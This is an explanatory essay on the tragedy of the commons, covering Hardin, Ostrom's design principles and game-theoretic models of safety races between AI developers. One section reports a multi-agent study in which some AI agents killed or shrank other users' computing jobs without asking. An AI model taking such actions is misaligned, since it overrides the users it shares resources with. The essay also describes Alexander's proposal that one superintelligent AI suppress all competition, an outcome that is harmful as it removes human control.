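# The tragedy of the commons in AI: safety, races and shared information

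## Hardin's model of the commons and Ostrom's reply

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who can all freely use a shared resource will keep using it until they ruin it, although none of them wants that result. The American biologist Garrett Hardin made this argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) using the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, because that damage is spread across every herd. Every herder has the same incentive, so the herds grow until the grass gives out. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leads to a result worse for all. Writers on AI have since applied the model to races between AI developers and to shared information.

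### The herder's sum

If one more animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and does total damage *k* to all the herds, spread evenly among *n* herders, each herder bears *k/n*. A herder who thinks only of private profit adds the animal whenever *k/n* is less than 1.

In an example with ten herders, each added animal gains its owner 1 and does a total damage of 3, which the herders share equally. The owner loses 0.3 and comes out 0.7 ahead, but the group as a whole is 2 worse off. If all ten herders add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3, so everybody ends up 2 worse off.

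The tragedy requires *k* to be above 1 and below *n*. If *k* is below 1, the extra animal benefits the group overall. If *k* is above *n*, the herder's own share of the damage exceeds the gain, so the herder has no reason to add the animal. For example, with a damage of 3 and only two herders, each would bear 1.5, and neither would add the animal. Hardin's own figures do not quite lead to the ruin he predicted. He put the gain at "nearly +1" and the herder's loss at a fraction of −1, which, taken literally, leaves the group roughly where it started. Ruin follows only if we assume that each new animal does more harm than the last as the pasture fills, which is reasonable for grass.

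For two herders the damage therefore has to lie between 1 and 2. With *k* at 1.5, each new animal costs each herder 0.75, and the results (first herder, then second) look like this:

| | Second herder holds back | Second herder adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.75, +0.25 |
| **First herder adds an animal** | +0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If the second herder holds back, the first gains 0.25 by adding an animal and nothing by holding back. If the second adds one, the first loses 0.5 by adding and 0.75 by holding back. The first herder therefore does better by adding in either case, and so does the second. Both add and lose 0.5 each, though both would have preferred to hold back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint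 defection. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

### Where the essay came from

Most of this argument predates 1968. *The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) traces the complaint from Aristotle, who remarked that people take the least care of what the greatest number share, through English farming manuals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Hardin took his cattle example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford professor of political economy who published two lectures on population in 1833.

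Lloyd began with two people who work jointly and split the proceeds. Each gets half the benefit of any extra effort and bears half the loss from any slacking, so each has half the usual motive to work. Similarly, two people who share a purse spend a guinea as readily as they would spend half a guinea of their own. With many partners, the motives to work and to save both vanish. Lloyd then applied this reasoning to cattle on a common pasture, and from there to children. Parents who bring one more worker into a crowded labour market are like herders who put one more cow on the common, because the food the newcomer eats comes mostly out of other people's shares. The economist Thomas Malthus had blamed overpopulation on passion getting the better of reason. Lloyd replied that reasonable parents would also have too many children, and that the fault might lie in how their society was arranged.

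Hardin was also concerned with population growth. According to Banner, the explanation of the commons fills five short paragraphs of a six-page article, and the rest is largely a case for population control, with one subheading that reads "Freedom to Breed is Intolerable". Hardin thought the welfare state spread the cost of each child over everybody, and he wanted governments to limit births. Readers soon dropped the argument about population. By 1975 a collection for law students was using the essay to explain why private property exists, and its introduction to the piece did not mention overpopulation.

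Hardin's essay opens with the nuclear arms race. He quoted two writers on nuclear war, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, who held that both sides were gaining military power while losing security, and that more science and technology would only make things worse. Hardin was interested in the kind of conclusion they reached, that some problems have no technical solution. Better grass would not save the pasture either, since the herders would add animals until they reached the new limit.

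### Pollution, conscience and coercion

Hardin's essay also made the lasting point that people can spoil a commons by what they put in as well as by what they take out. A factory that tips its waste into a river saves the whole cost of treating it and bears only a small part of the harm, just as a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the overgrazing. The remedies differ, because an owner can fence a pasture and has reason to look after the grass inside, but air and running water are hard to fence. Private property may even make pollution worse. Hardin gave the example of a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream, and who has trouble seeing why there should be no right to muddy the water flowing past the door. He proposed controlling pollution through laws and taxes.

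Hardin's second idea is that appeals to conscience are worse than useless. Suppose a government asks people to have fewer children for the common good. People who ignore the appeal will have more children than those who comply, and if children tend to share their parents' attitude, fewer people in the next generation will respond. Over enough generations, the appeal will breed conscience out of the population. Children could acquire the attitude through either genes or upbringing. The argument assumes that restraint shrinks the restrained party's share of the next round and that the disposition passes on. The conclusion fails if either assumption is false, and Hardin did not measure either of them.

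Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". People try to prevent bank robbery by passing laws that bind everyone, themselves included, rather than by appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility. Few enjoy paying taxes, but most would rather have everyone compelled to pay than leave the conscientious to pay alone. Similarly, each herder would vote for a grazing limit that none would keep alone. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, found two forms of such coercion in Hardin's essay, government regulation and private property, both of which depend on the state to create and enforce the rules.

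### Open access and the four types of goods

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, objected that Hardin had described only a special case. His pasture has no owner or membership and is under open access, meaning that anyone may use it and no rule limits how much. In a historical commons, by contrast, a community held the resource, decided who could use it and on what terms, and could keep outsiders off. Banner records that defenders of England's common fields had made the same point against the enclosers, arguing that established norms already regulated the grazing. Frischmann and colleagues add that Hardin did not distinguish the resource from the way people govern it. Whether a pasture is ruined depends a good deal on how it is governed.

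Ostrom and her husband Vincent also classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Both properties are matters of degree, but combining their extremes gives four types of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater | Public goods: knowledge, national defence, weather forecasts |
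| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

The two types in the upper row go wrong in different ways. Overuse can deplete a common-pool resource, such as a fishery. A public good, such as a theorem, is not used up when people read it, but too few people may help produce it because each can wait for someone else to do so. This is free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing, and Lloyd's slacking partner is an early example. Frischmann and colleagues complain that economists came to use "tragedy of the commons" as a loose name for free riding in general. They also point out that free riding often does no harm, and that some shared things, such as roads and trade routes, can become more valuable to everyone as more people use them.

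### What happens when the herders can talk

Herders can talk to each other, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police keep apart. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, observed that Hardin's seemingly inescapable logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the character of the resource. Whether people can communicate is one assumption that experimenters can vary in a laboratory. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested promises alone, punishment alone and the two together.

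The basic set-up gave each of eight subjects an endowment of tokens to divide between two investments. One paid a fixed return per token. The other was a common pool whose total yield rose at first and then fell as the group put more in, and each subject received a share of the yield in proportion to tokens invested. With *w* for the fixed return, *e* for the endowment, *x* for the subject's tokens in the pool, *X* for everybody's together and *F(X)* for the pool's total yield, a subject who used the pool earned

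*w(e − x) + (x/X) · F(X)*

Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 8 tokens each, 64 in all. The group would earn considerably more if it put in only 36. Subjects who played anonymously and without talking did even worse than the theory predicted, putting in more than 64.

After ten silent rounds, the experimenters let subjects talk face to face before they went back to their terminals and decided in private. Nothing enforced a promise, so the theory predicted that this "cheap talk", as economists call it, would change nothing. But joint returns rose a great deal. Subjects worked out the best total, agreed on shares and mostly kept to them. When the total was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was.

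Groups that could punish but not talk did less well. Subjects who could pay a fee to fine one another did so far more often than the predicted zero, and overuse fell, but the fees and fines added up to more than the gain. Some fines looked like revenge by people who had been fined themselves. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum after paying for the few fines they needed.

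Later work supports the finding about talk more firmly than the finding about fines. Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that experimenters have replicated the effect of communication in the laboratory and the field. Possible explanations include that talking helps people understand the game, lets them judge who is likely to cooperate and creates norms. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, an experiment with a differently shaped payoff, found that peer punishment did not increase cooperation, with or without talk. The size of the gain from talk also varies. In *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, Mestelman (2014) compares two versions of the original game in which groups could talk. They reached nearly 100 percent of the best return when endowments were small, but only about 60 percent when endowments were large and the temptation to overuse was presumably greater.

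Villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests behaved much like the students. Players in five villages could talk between rounds, while those in five others faced an official limit on what they could take from an imaginary forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the limit took more than those who could talk. The weakly enforced outside rule seems to have displaced some of the restraint that people would have shown without it.

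### The design principles

Some irrigation communities have lasted for centuries. To find out why, Ostrom's group at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and coded the usable ones, which included 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of these groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation at all. Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that led to success. The team found 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about when, where and how much they may take, but rules that worked in one place failed in another. So she looked instead for more general features that the long-lived systems shared and the failed ones lacked. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight, which she called design principles, though she did not suppose that the fishers and farmers had ever thought in those terms.

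Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the eight principles against 91 studies. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the mean was 3.73. They also split three of the principles into two parts each, then coded 77 individual cases for success or failure and for the presence of each principle. A case supports a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it. The table lists the principles in plain words with the counts.

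| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2a. The rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
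| 3. Most users have a say in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| 4a. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. The government respects users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
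| 8. Larger systems have layers of governance, one inside another | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many supporting as opposing cases. The eighth, nested layers, has the weakest support. Nested layers were also present in most of the failures, and their association with success was significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.065), while the other principles were all significant at 5 percent. The result is most lopsided for monitors who answer to the users, though only nine of the failures had data on this.

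This is good evidence by the standards of field research on institutions, but it has some weaknesses. Many case studies did not cover several of the principles, so each row is based on a different subset of between 22 and 63 cases. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and drew partly on its library, although they guarded against bias by having two people score each study and keeping the lower score when they disagreed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Cox and colleagues discuss a study of 95 village forests in India in which the forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition.

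The nine purely theoretical works in the sample were much less supportive, with a mean of 2.33. Their most common criticism was that the principle of clear boundaries is too rigid. Herding peoples in the Sahel, for instance, negotiate access to overlapping zones as the need arises. Other critics worried that a village assembly can exist formally while powerful locals control it. Some argued that people with strong ties to one another may not need penalties.

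### What Ostrom did not claim

Ostrom thought Hardin was badly wrong to treat users as helpless, but she accepted that tragedies happen. Her experiments produced one every time the subjects were anonymous and could not communicate, and she concluded that the pessimistic theory predicts behaviour fairly well under those conditions. She also said that many real groups had tried to organise and failed.

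Ostrom did not want self-government to replace the state and the market everywhere. *Addressing misperceptions of Governing the Commons (2018)* describes user self-governance as a third alternative to the two that Hardin allowed. Ostrom's forest research found successes and failures under government, private and communal ownership. In one comparison of 163 forests, the 76 that governments had legally protected were neither denser nor thinner than the other 87, which is evidence against the ideas that state protection always works and that it always fails. Ostrom's principles also give the state a role. The seventh depends on officials tolerating self-government, and the irrigation communities of northern New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago.

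Scale is the harder problem. Most of the successes are fisheries, forests and canals whose users can identify one another, and the laboratory groups had eight members. Ostrom proposed the eighth principle as the way to govern larger systems, by building them up from smaller ones, but it has the weakest support of the eight. Half a century after Hardin's essay, Frischmann and colleagues still listed whether, when and how commons governance can scale as an open research question.

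## The argument that competition makes AI developers cut safety

In 2014 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay that people worried about AI still use to explain why developers might take risks that none of them wants. The essay describes multipolar traps, competitions in which each party must sacrifice something it values or lose to those who do. Alexander called the force behind these traps Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He did not think anyone was in charge of it. People can all hate a system and still keep it going, because each would lose by being the first to stop.

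### The fish farms

One of Alexander's examples has 1,000 fish farms on a lake, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from any one farm costs every farm, including the polluter, $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then unplugs the filter saves $300, loses $1 and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and unplug theirs, until every farm is back to earning nothing.

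A filter is worth $1,000 to all the farms on the lake combined but only $1 to the farm that pays for it, so the example has the structure of Hardin's pasture. Alexander thought a voluntary pact would fail too, since each owner would rather let the others sign. By his figures, though, a pact benefits its members once more than 300 farms keep it. With 400 members, each member earns $100 and each outsider $400, which is better for everybody than having no pact. But a member can raise its earnings from $100 to $399 by leaving.

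Alexander saw the same structure in arms races, sweatshops and overpopulation. In his example, rats that limit their litters for the good of their island are replaced by the descendants of rats that do not. Hardin made the same argument about conscientious parents.

### Four brakes and a gardener

Without restraints, competition would have destroyed most of what people value long ago. Alexander named four restraints. First, people with a surplus can spend time on art or friendship without losing out to harsher rivals. Second, there are physical limits, so even a slave owner who cared only about profit had to let slaves eat and sleep. Third, competition can serve human values, since a coffee plantation has to grow coffee that customers will buy and offer conditions that workers will accept. Fourth, people coordinate through laws, guilds and shunning cheats.

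Alexander expected technology to weaken all four restraints on competition. Machines do not need sleep, and digital minds that could copy themselves would soon use up any surplus. A plantation with robot pickers no longer has to please its workers, and businesses have little reason to please customers who cannot find work. Technology can help people coordinate, but he thought people could not successfully coordinate against an AI more powerful than all of them combined.

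His remedy was a single "gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition, including competition for its own place. He had considered human monarchs for the same role but conceded that one might get a Stalin. Some readers added that even a dictator faces competition, because he has to keep generals and officials loyal. The remedy also gives AI developers more reason to hurry if they believe that the first superintelligence will rule the world.

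### Why good intentions may not help

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2023 TED talk. She warned that AI companies were sacrificing safety for capability, pointed to past treaties as proof that people can escape such traps, and called for leaders who would compete over safety instead, an idea often called a race to the top. A researcher in AI alignment and game theory liked the talk but doubted this last proposal, because a chief executive who refused to race might be fired. The researcher thought it better to ask how much a leader loses by slowing down, and whether anyone can change the conditions so that the safer company wins.

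Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger similarly argue that if one company gains from a dangerous shortcut, even well-meaning competitors have to copy it or lose to that company. Harris holds that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the racers coordinate.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit intended to work free of financial pressure, but in 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left and founded Anthropic, which started with safety research and then decided that it had to sell products too. Both examples fit the argument, but neither shows that either company's AI became less safe as a result.

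Hendrycks's examples of competition leading to deaths come from older industries. Ford, losing sales to imports, scheduled only 25 months to develop the Pinto and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing rushed an aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### The games in Hendrycks's textbook

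Hendrycks uses several games to describe AI races.

| Game | Main use in the textbook | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arms spending, price cuts | Both sides bear the cost and neither gets ahead |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Early release of chatbots | Companies that had held back follow the first to release |
| Attrition model | Corporate AI races | The prize goes to whoever will tolerate the most risk |
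| Security dilemma | Military AI | Each side arms out of fear and so frightens the other |
| Free riding among many players | Automated armies and economies | Restraint costs each party a lot and does little to protect it |

The attrition model resembles an auction in which competitors bid with risk instead of money, and everybody bears the risk they bid. Hendrycks reports that two equally well-informed competitors will bid up to a one-third chance of disaster, and suggests that companies fighting for survival might accept those odds of an existential catastrophe. The figure is best taken as an illustration, because the arithmetic is loose. He describes the result as a one-third loss in expected value, but if the disaster is as bad as the prize is good, as he assumes, a one-third chance of it would cut the expected value by two-thirds.

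The book gives a simpler example than the auction. Military leaders see a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they automate their weapons, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they do not. Leaders who think defeat would end everything they care about may well automate.

Hendrycks uses "tragedy of the commons" for resources that people can deplete, such as rainforests, and does not call safety a commons when he discusses these races. In his account, nations that hold back on military AI "contribute" to collective safety and the others free ride, which makes safety sound more like a public good.

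### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

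A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and a team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by going just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

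*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader takes every precaution. The follower loses in all of these cases, but its presence makes the leader take risks.

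*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can increase the danger, mainly because the gap between the best team and the runner-up tends to shrink as more teams join. More surprisingly, it also finds that teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, and *n* teams choose their safety levels without knowing any capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also lowers its payoff by *x* if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*). When all capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the average safety level is only *μ*/((*n*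 + 1)*e*). With *μ* at 0.6 and full enmity, the risks of disaster are as follows.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows all capabilities (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 88% | 90% |

Teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own have to allow for the chance that they are far ahead or far behind, in which case cutting safety would gain them nothing. Teams that know they are almost equal take almost no precautions. The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, which the model represents with a larger *μ*. If *μ* is 2, two hostile teams with no knowledge of capabilities take every precaution. The finding that information can increase danger concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not count against letting rivals inspect one's safety measures.

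### Rivals in the safety policies

Some AI developers have put this reasoning into their safety policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

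Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, because in their model a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

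These policies are good evidence that competition weakens the safety commitments companies are willing to make. They are weaker evidence about what companies do, since a clause that permits lower standards does not show that any company has used it. A company could also cite a rival as an excuse to loosen restrictions it disliked for other reasons.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

If Alexander is right, a single party acting for everybody should do better than many parties acting for themselves. Hendrycks adds that people could not escape a commons problem by handing it to AI representatives, because the representatives would inherit the same incentives. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran a small-scale comparison of single and multiple decision-makers, using AI agents.

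The study used 77 scenarios in four settings where several users want more than a shared resource can provide. Researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients share a clinic's full calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In the others, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other in some arrangements but not in others. Most arrangements were run 20 times per scenario. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents could message each other.

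| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: one per user | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

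Greed explains little of the gap. In the computing task, larger teams' lower scores were associated mainly with spending on jobs that never finished, but also with late starts and inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. This is consistent with nobody taking charge of setting priorities for the shared budget. OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often failed urgent patients by booking them for a later day because the agents would not displace a routine appointment. In the shared orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often went ahead before the message arrived.

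The teams also improved without a gardener. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight then beat the single agent, though teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, clearer instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent. Talking helped less reliably than in Ostrom's experiments. It raised Opus 5 teams from 7 to 30 percent in the computing task, but in the clinic, where agents could read shared notes anyway, silent Opus 5 teams did better than talking ones, by 81.0 to 69.5 percent.

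The experiment shows that separate agents can serve their users badly as a group, mostly because they coordinate poorly. The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies, because the agents had no safety precautions to cut and nothing to gain from finishing before the others.

### Do real competitors behave this way?

Critics of Alexander think that his players are too selfish and his games too short. One reply points out that even real prisoners often cooperate when researchers have them play the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that niceness could win if people were 95 percent selfish instead of 100. Most dilemmas in ordinary life also repeat, so people have reason to build a reputation, and they develop norms that punish cheats. Businesses do not always compete until one of them fails. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were exhausting each other until early 2000, when they agreed to merge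 because they feared a market crash.

In Alexander's example, slight concern for the neighbours would not change a fish farmer's decision. A farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count about $51 of harm against a saving of $300, and would still unplug the filter. Slight concern also makes little difference in the racing model. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.95 lowers the risk of disaster only from 80 to 79 percent.

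A much better reply is that the farms face this choice every month. Suppose they would all stop filtering permanently once one of them cheated. The cheat would give up $700 a month for $999 once and nothing afterwards, which pays only if the chance of another month is below about 30 percent. But carrying out this threat would also ruin the 999 innocent farms, so owners may not believe that the others would do it. A penalty that falls only on the cheat, like those in the long-lived commons Ostrom studied, would be easier to believe.

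AI developers meet some of the conditions for cooperation. There are few leading companies, they watch one another closely, and they release new models every few months, so a company that cuts safety today will face the same rivals again soon. But Hendrycks notes that cooperation can break down when players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone expects one, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume a single round, because their race ends with the first powerful AI. The critics' case is therefore stronger if developers expect to go on competing for many years than if they believe that one of them is about to win for good.

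## Whether AI safety is a commons, and whether developers can govern it

The race argument assumes that a developer gains by cutting safety whatever its rivals do. That depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is and how much it would suffer from one. A developer that expects rushing to end badly may prefer to be careful if its rivals are careful too.

### When caution pays

Suppose two developers can each be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each earns 3, since neither gets ahead. If only one rushes, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. If either or both rush, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses 10, so both expected payoffs fall by 10*p*. The table shows the expected payoffs (first developer, then second) for two values of *p*.

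| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First rushes, second is careful | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Both rush | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

When *p* is 0.1, a developer that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a rival that also rushes. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is 0.3, a developer with a careful rival earns 3 by being careful and only 2 by rushing, but it still does better to rush if the rival rushes. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

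Rushing always gains a developer 2, because it earns 5 instead of 3 or 3 instead of 1. It adds to the danger only if the other developer is careful, since otherwise the danger is there already. If a developer puts the chance that its rival is careful at *q*, caution therefore pays when

10*pq* > 2, which means *q* > 0.2/*p*

One game becomes the other when *p* is 0.2. Below that, caution isn't worthwhile for a developer, however much it trusts the other. When *p* is 0.3, each developer has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will be cautious for its own caution to be worthwhile. When *p* is 0.5, each has to be more than 40 percent sure.

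In the stag hunt, two developers that both prefer joint caution may still rush because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful. Inspections can solve that problem, since neither gains by rushing when it knows its rival is careful. Inspections alone don't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because there a developer gains by rushing even against a careful rival. Developers may also disagree about *p*. A developer that puts it at 0.1 will rush, and a rival that puts it at 0.3 and knows this will rush too.

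### Making cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in a game like the one above. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

| Factor | What it means | In the example, with *p* at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
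| High trust | The other developer will probably be careful | Has to exceed two-thirds |
| Shared upside | Joint caution pays well | 3 |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little by being careful alone | −2 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by rushing alone | 2 |
| Shared downside | Joint rushing is bad for both | 0 |

Changing any one of these four payoffs by 1 in the helpful direction lowers the trust needed from two-thirds to a half. With *p* at 0.1, no single change is enough. This fits Askell and colleagues' remark that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

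Fines are more powerful because they reduce the payoff from rushing no matter what the other developer does. In the example, when *p* is 0.3, a fine of 1 lowers the trust needed from two-thirds to one-third. A fine above 2 makes caution the better choice at any level of risk, even for a developer that expects its rival to rush.

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers punish them for safety failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

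Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that their analysis was pessimistic. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the first, in which case there is less reason to rush. They assumed that companies care only about profit to study the worst case, not because they believed it, and warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could make that true.

Two other models treat safety as a habit that spreads or dies out as developers copy whoever is doing well. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that developers' interests conflict with society's only under certain conditions, which depend on the risk and on how soon somebody can win. In a short race, developers that ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off. In a long race, more risk-taking sometimes benefits society, and strict rules would then do harm. LaCroix and Mohseni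 (2022), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, found that cooperation does best in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and where people think the risk of failure is high. Neither model uses data from AI companies, but both give reasons to ask how dangerous a particular system is before assuming that its developers face a tragedy of the commons.

### Whether developers already bear enough of the risk

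Some people deny that AI developers are in much of a trap. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, wrote that everyone might privately think the race was madness while nobody wanted to be the one urging caution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly everything. Matthew Barnett replied in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that this is not a tragedy of the commons. He argued that an AI that destroyed the world would kill the people who built it, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a factory does with its waste. He added that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier cures, would also reach everyone.

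Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a planner weighs faster growth against a one-time chance of extinction. He argued that each AI company makes much the same calculation, and that if some go faster than others would like, it is because they estimate the risks and benefits differently.

A developer who expects to die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to avoid one. In the example above, if each developer's loss from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 100, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 2 percent instead of 20 percent. But Hardin's herders also suffer when the pasture fails, and they still overgraze. A developer's own death would be a tiny share of the damage, one life out of about eight billion. Even when a developer's own loss is large enough to make the game a stag hunt, both sides may still rush because they distrust each other.

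Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, gave a better answer in the same discussion. A company or government in a race considers only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already pose. If a rival is about to build something equally dangerous, holding back does little to prevent a disaster and could lead to bankruptcy or domination by someone else. Power is also much harder to share than medicine. Shulman pointed out that OpenAI began partly because Elon Musk feared what Google's leaders might do with AGI. Each competitor accepts a little more risk to get ahead, and the new level becomes the baseline for the next competitor. The least worried competitor can set that baseline high from the start.

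This argument can hold even if everyone wants to avoid extinction. Shulman thinks most AI leaders believe the benefits exceed the dangers and would oppose a permanent ban. But he thinks most of those who expect to build AGI would first spend a year or two on safety work if competition allowed it.

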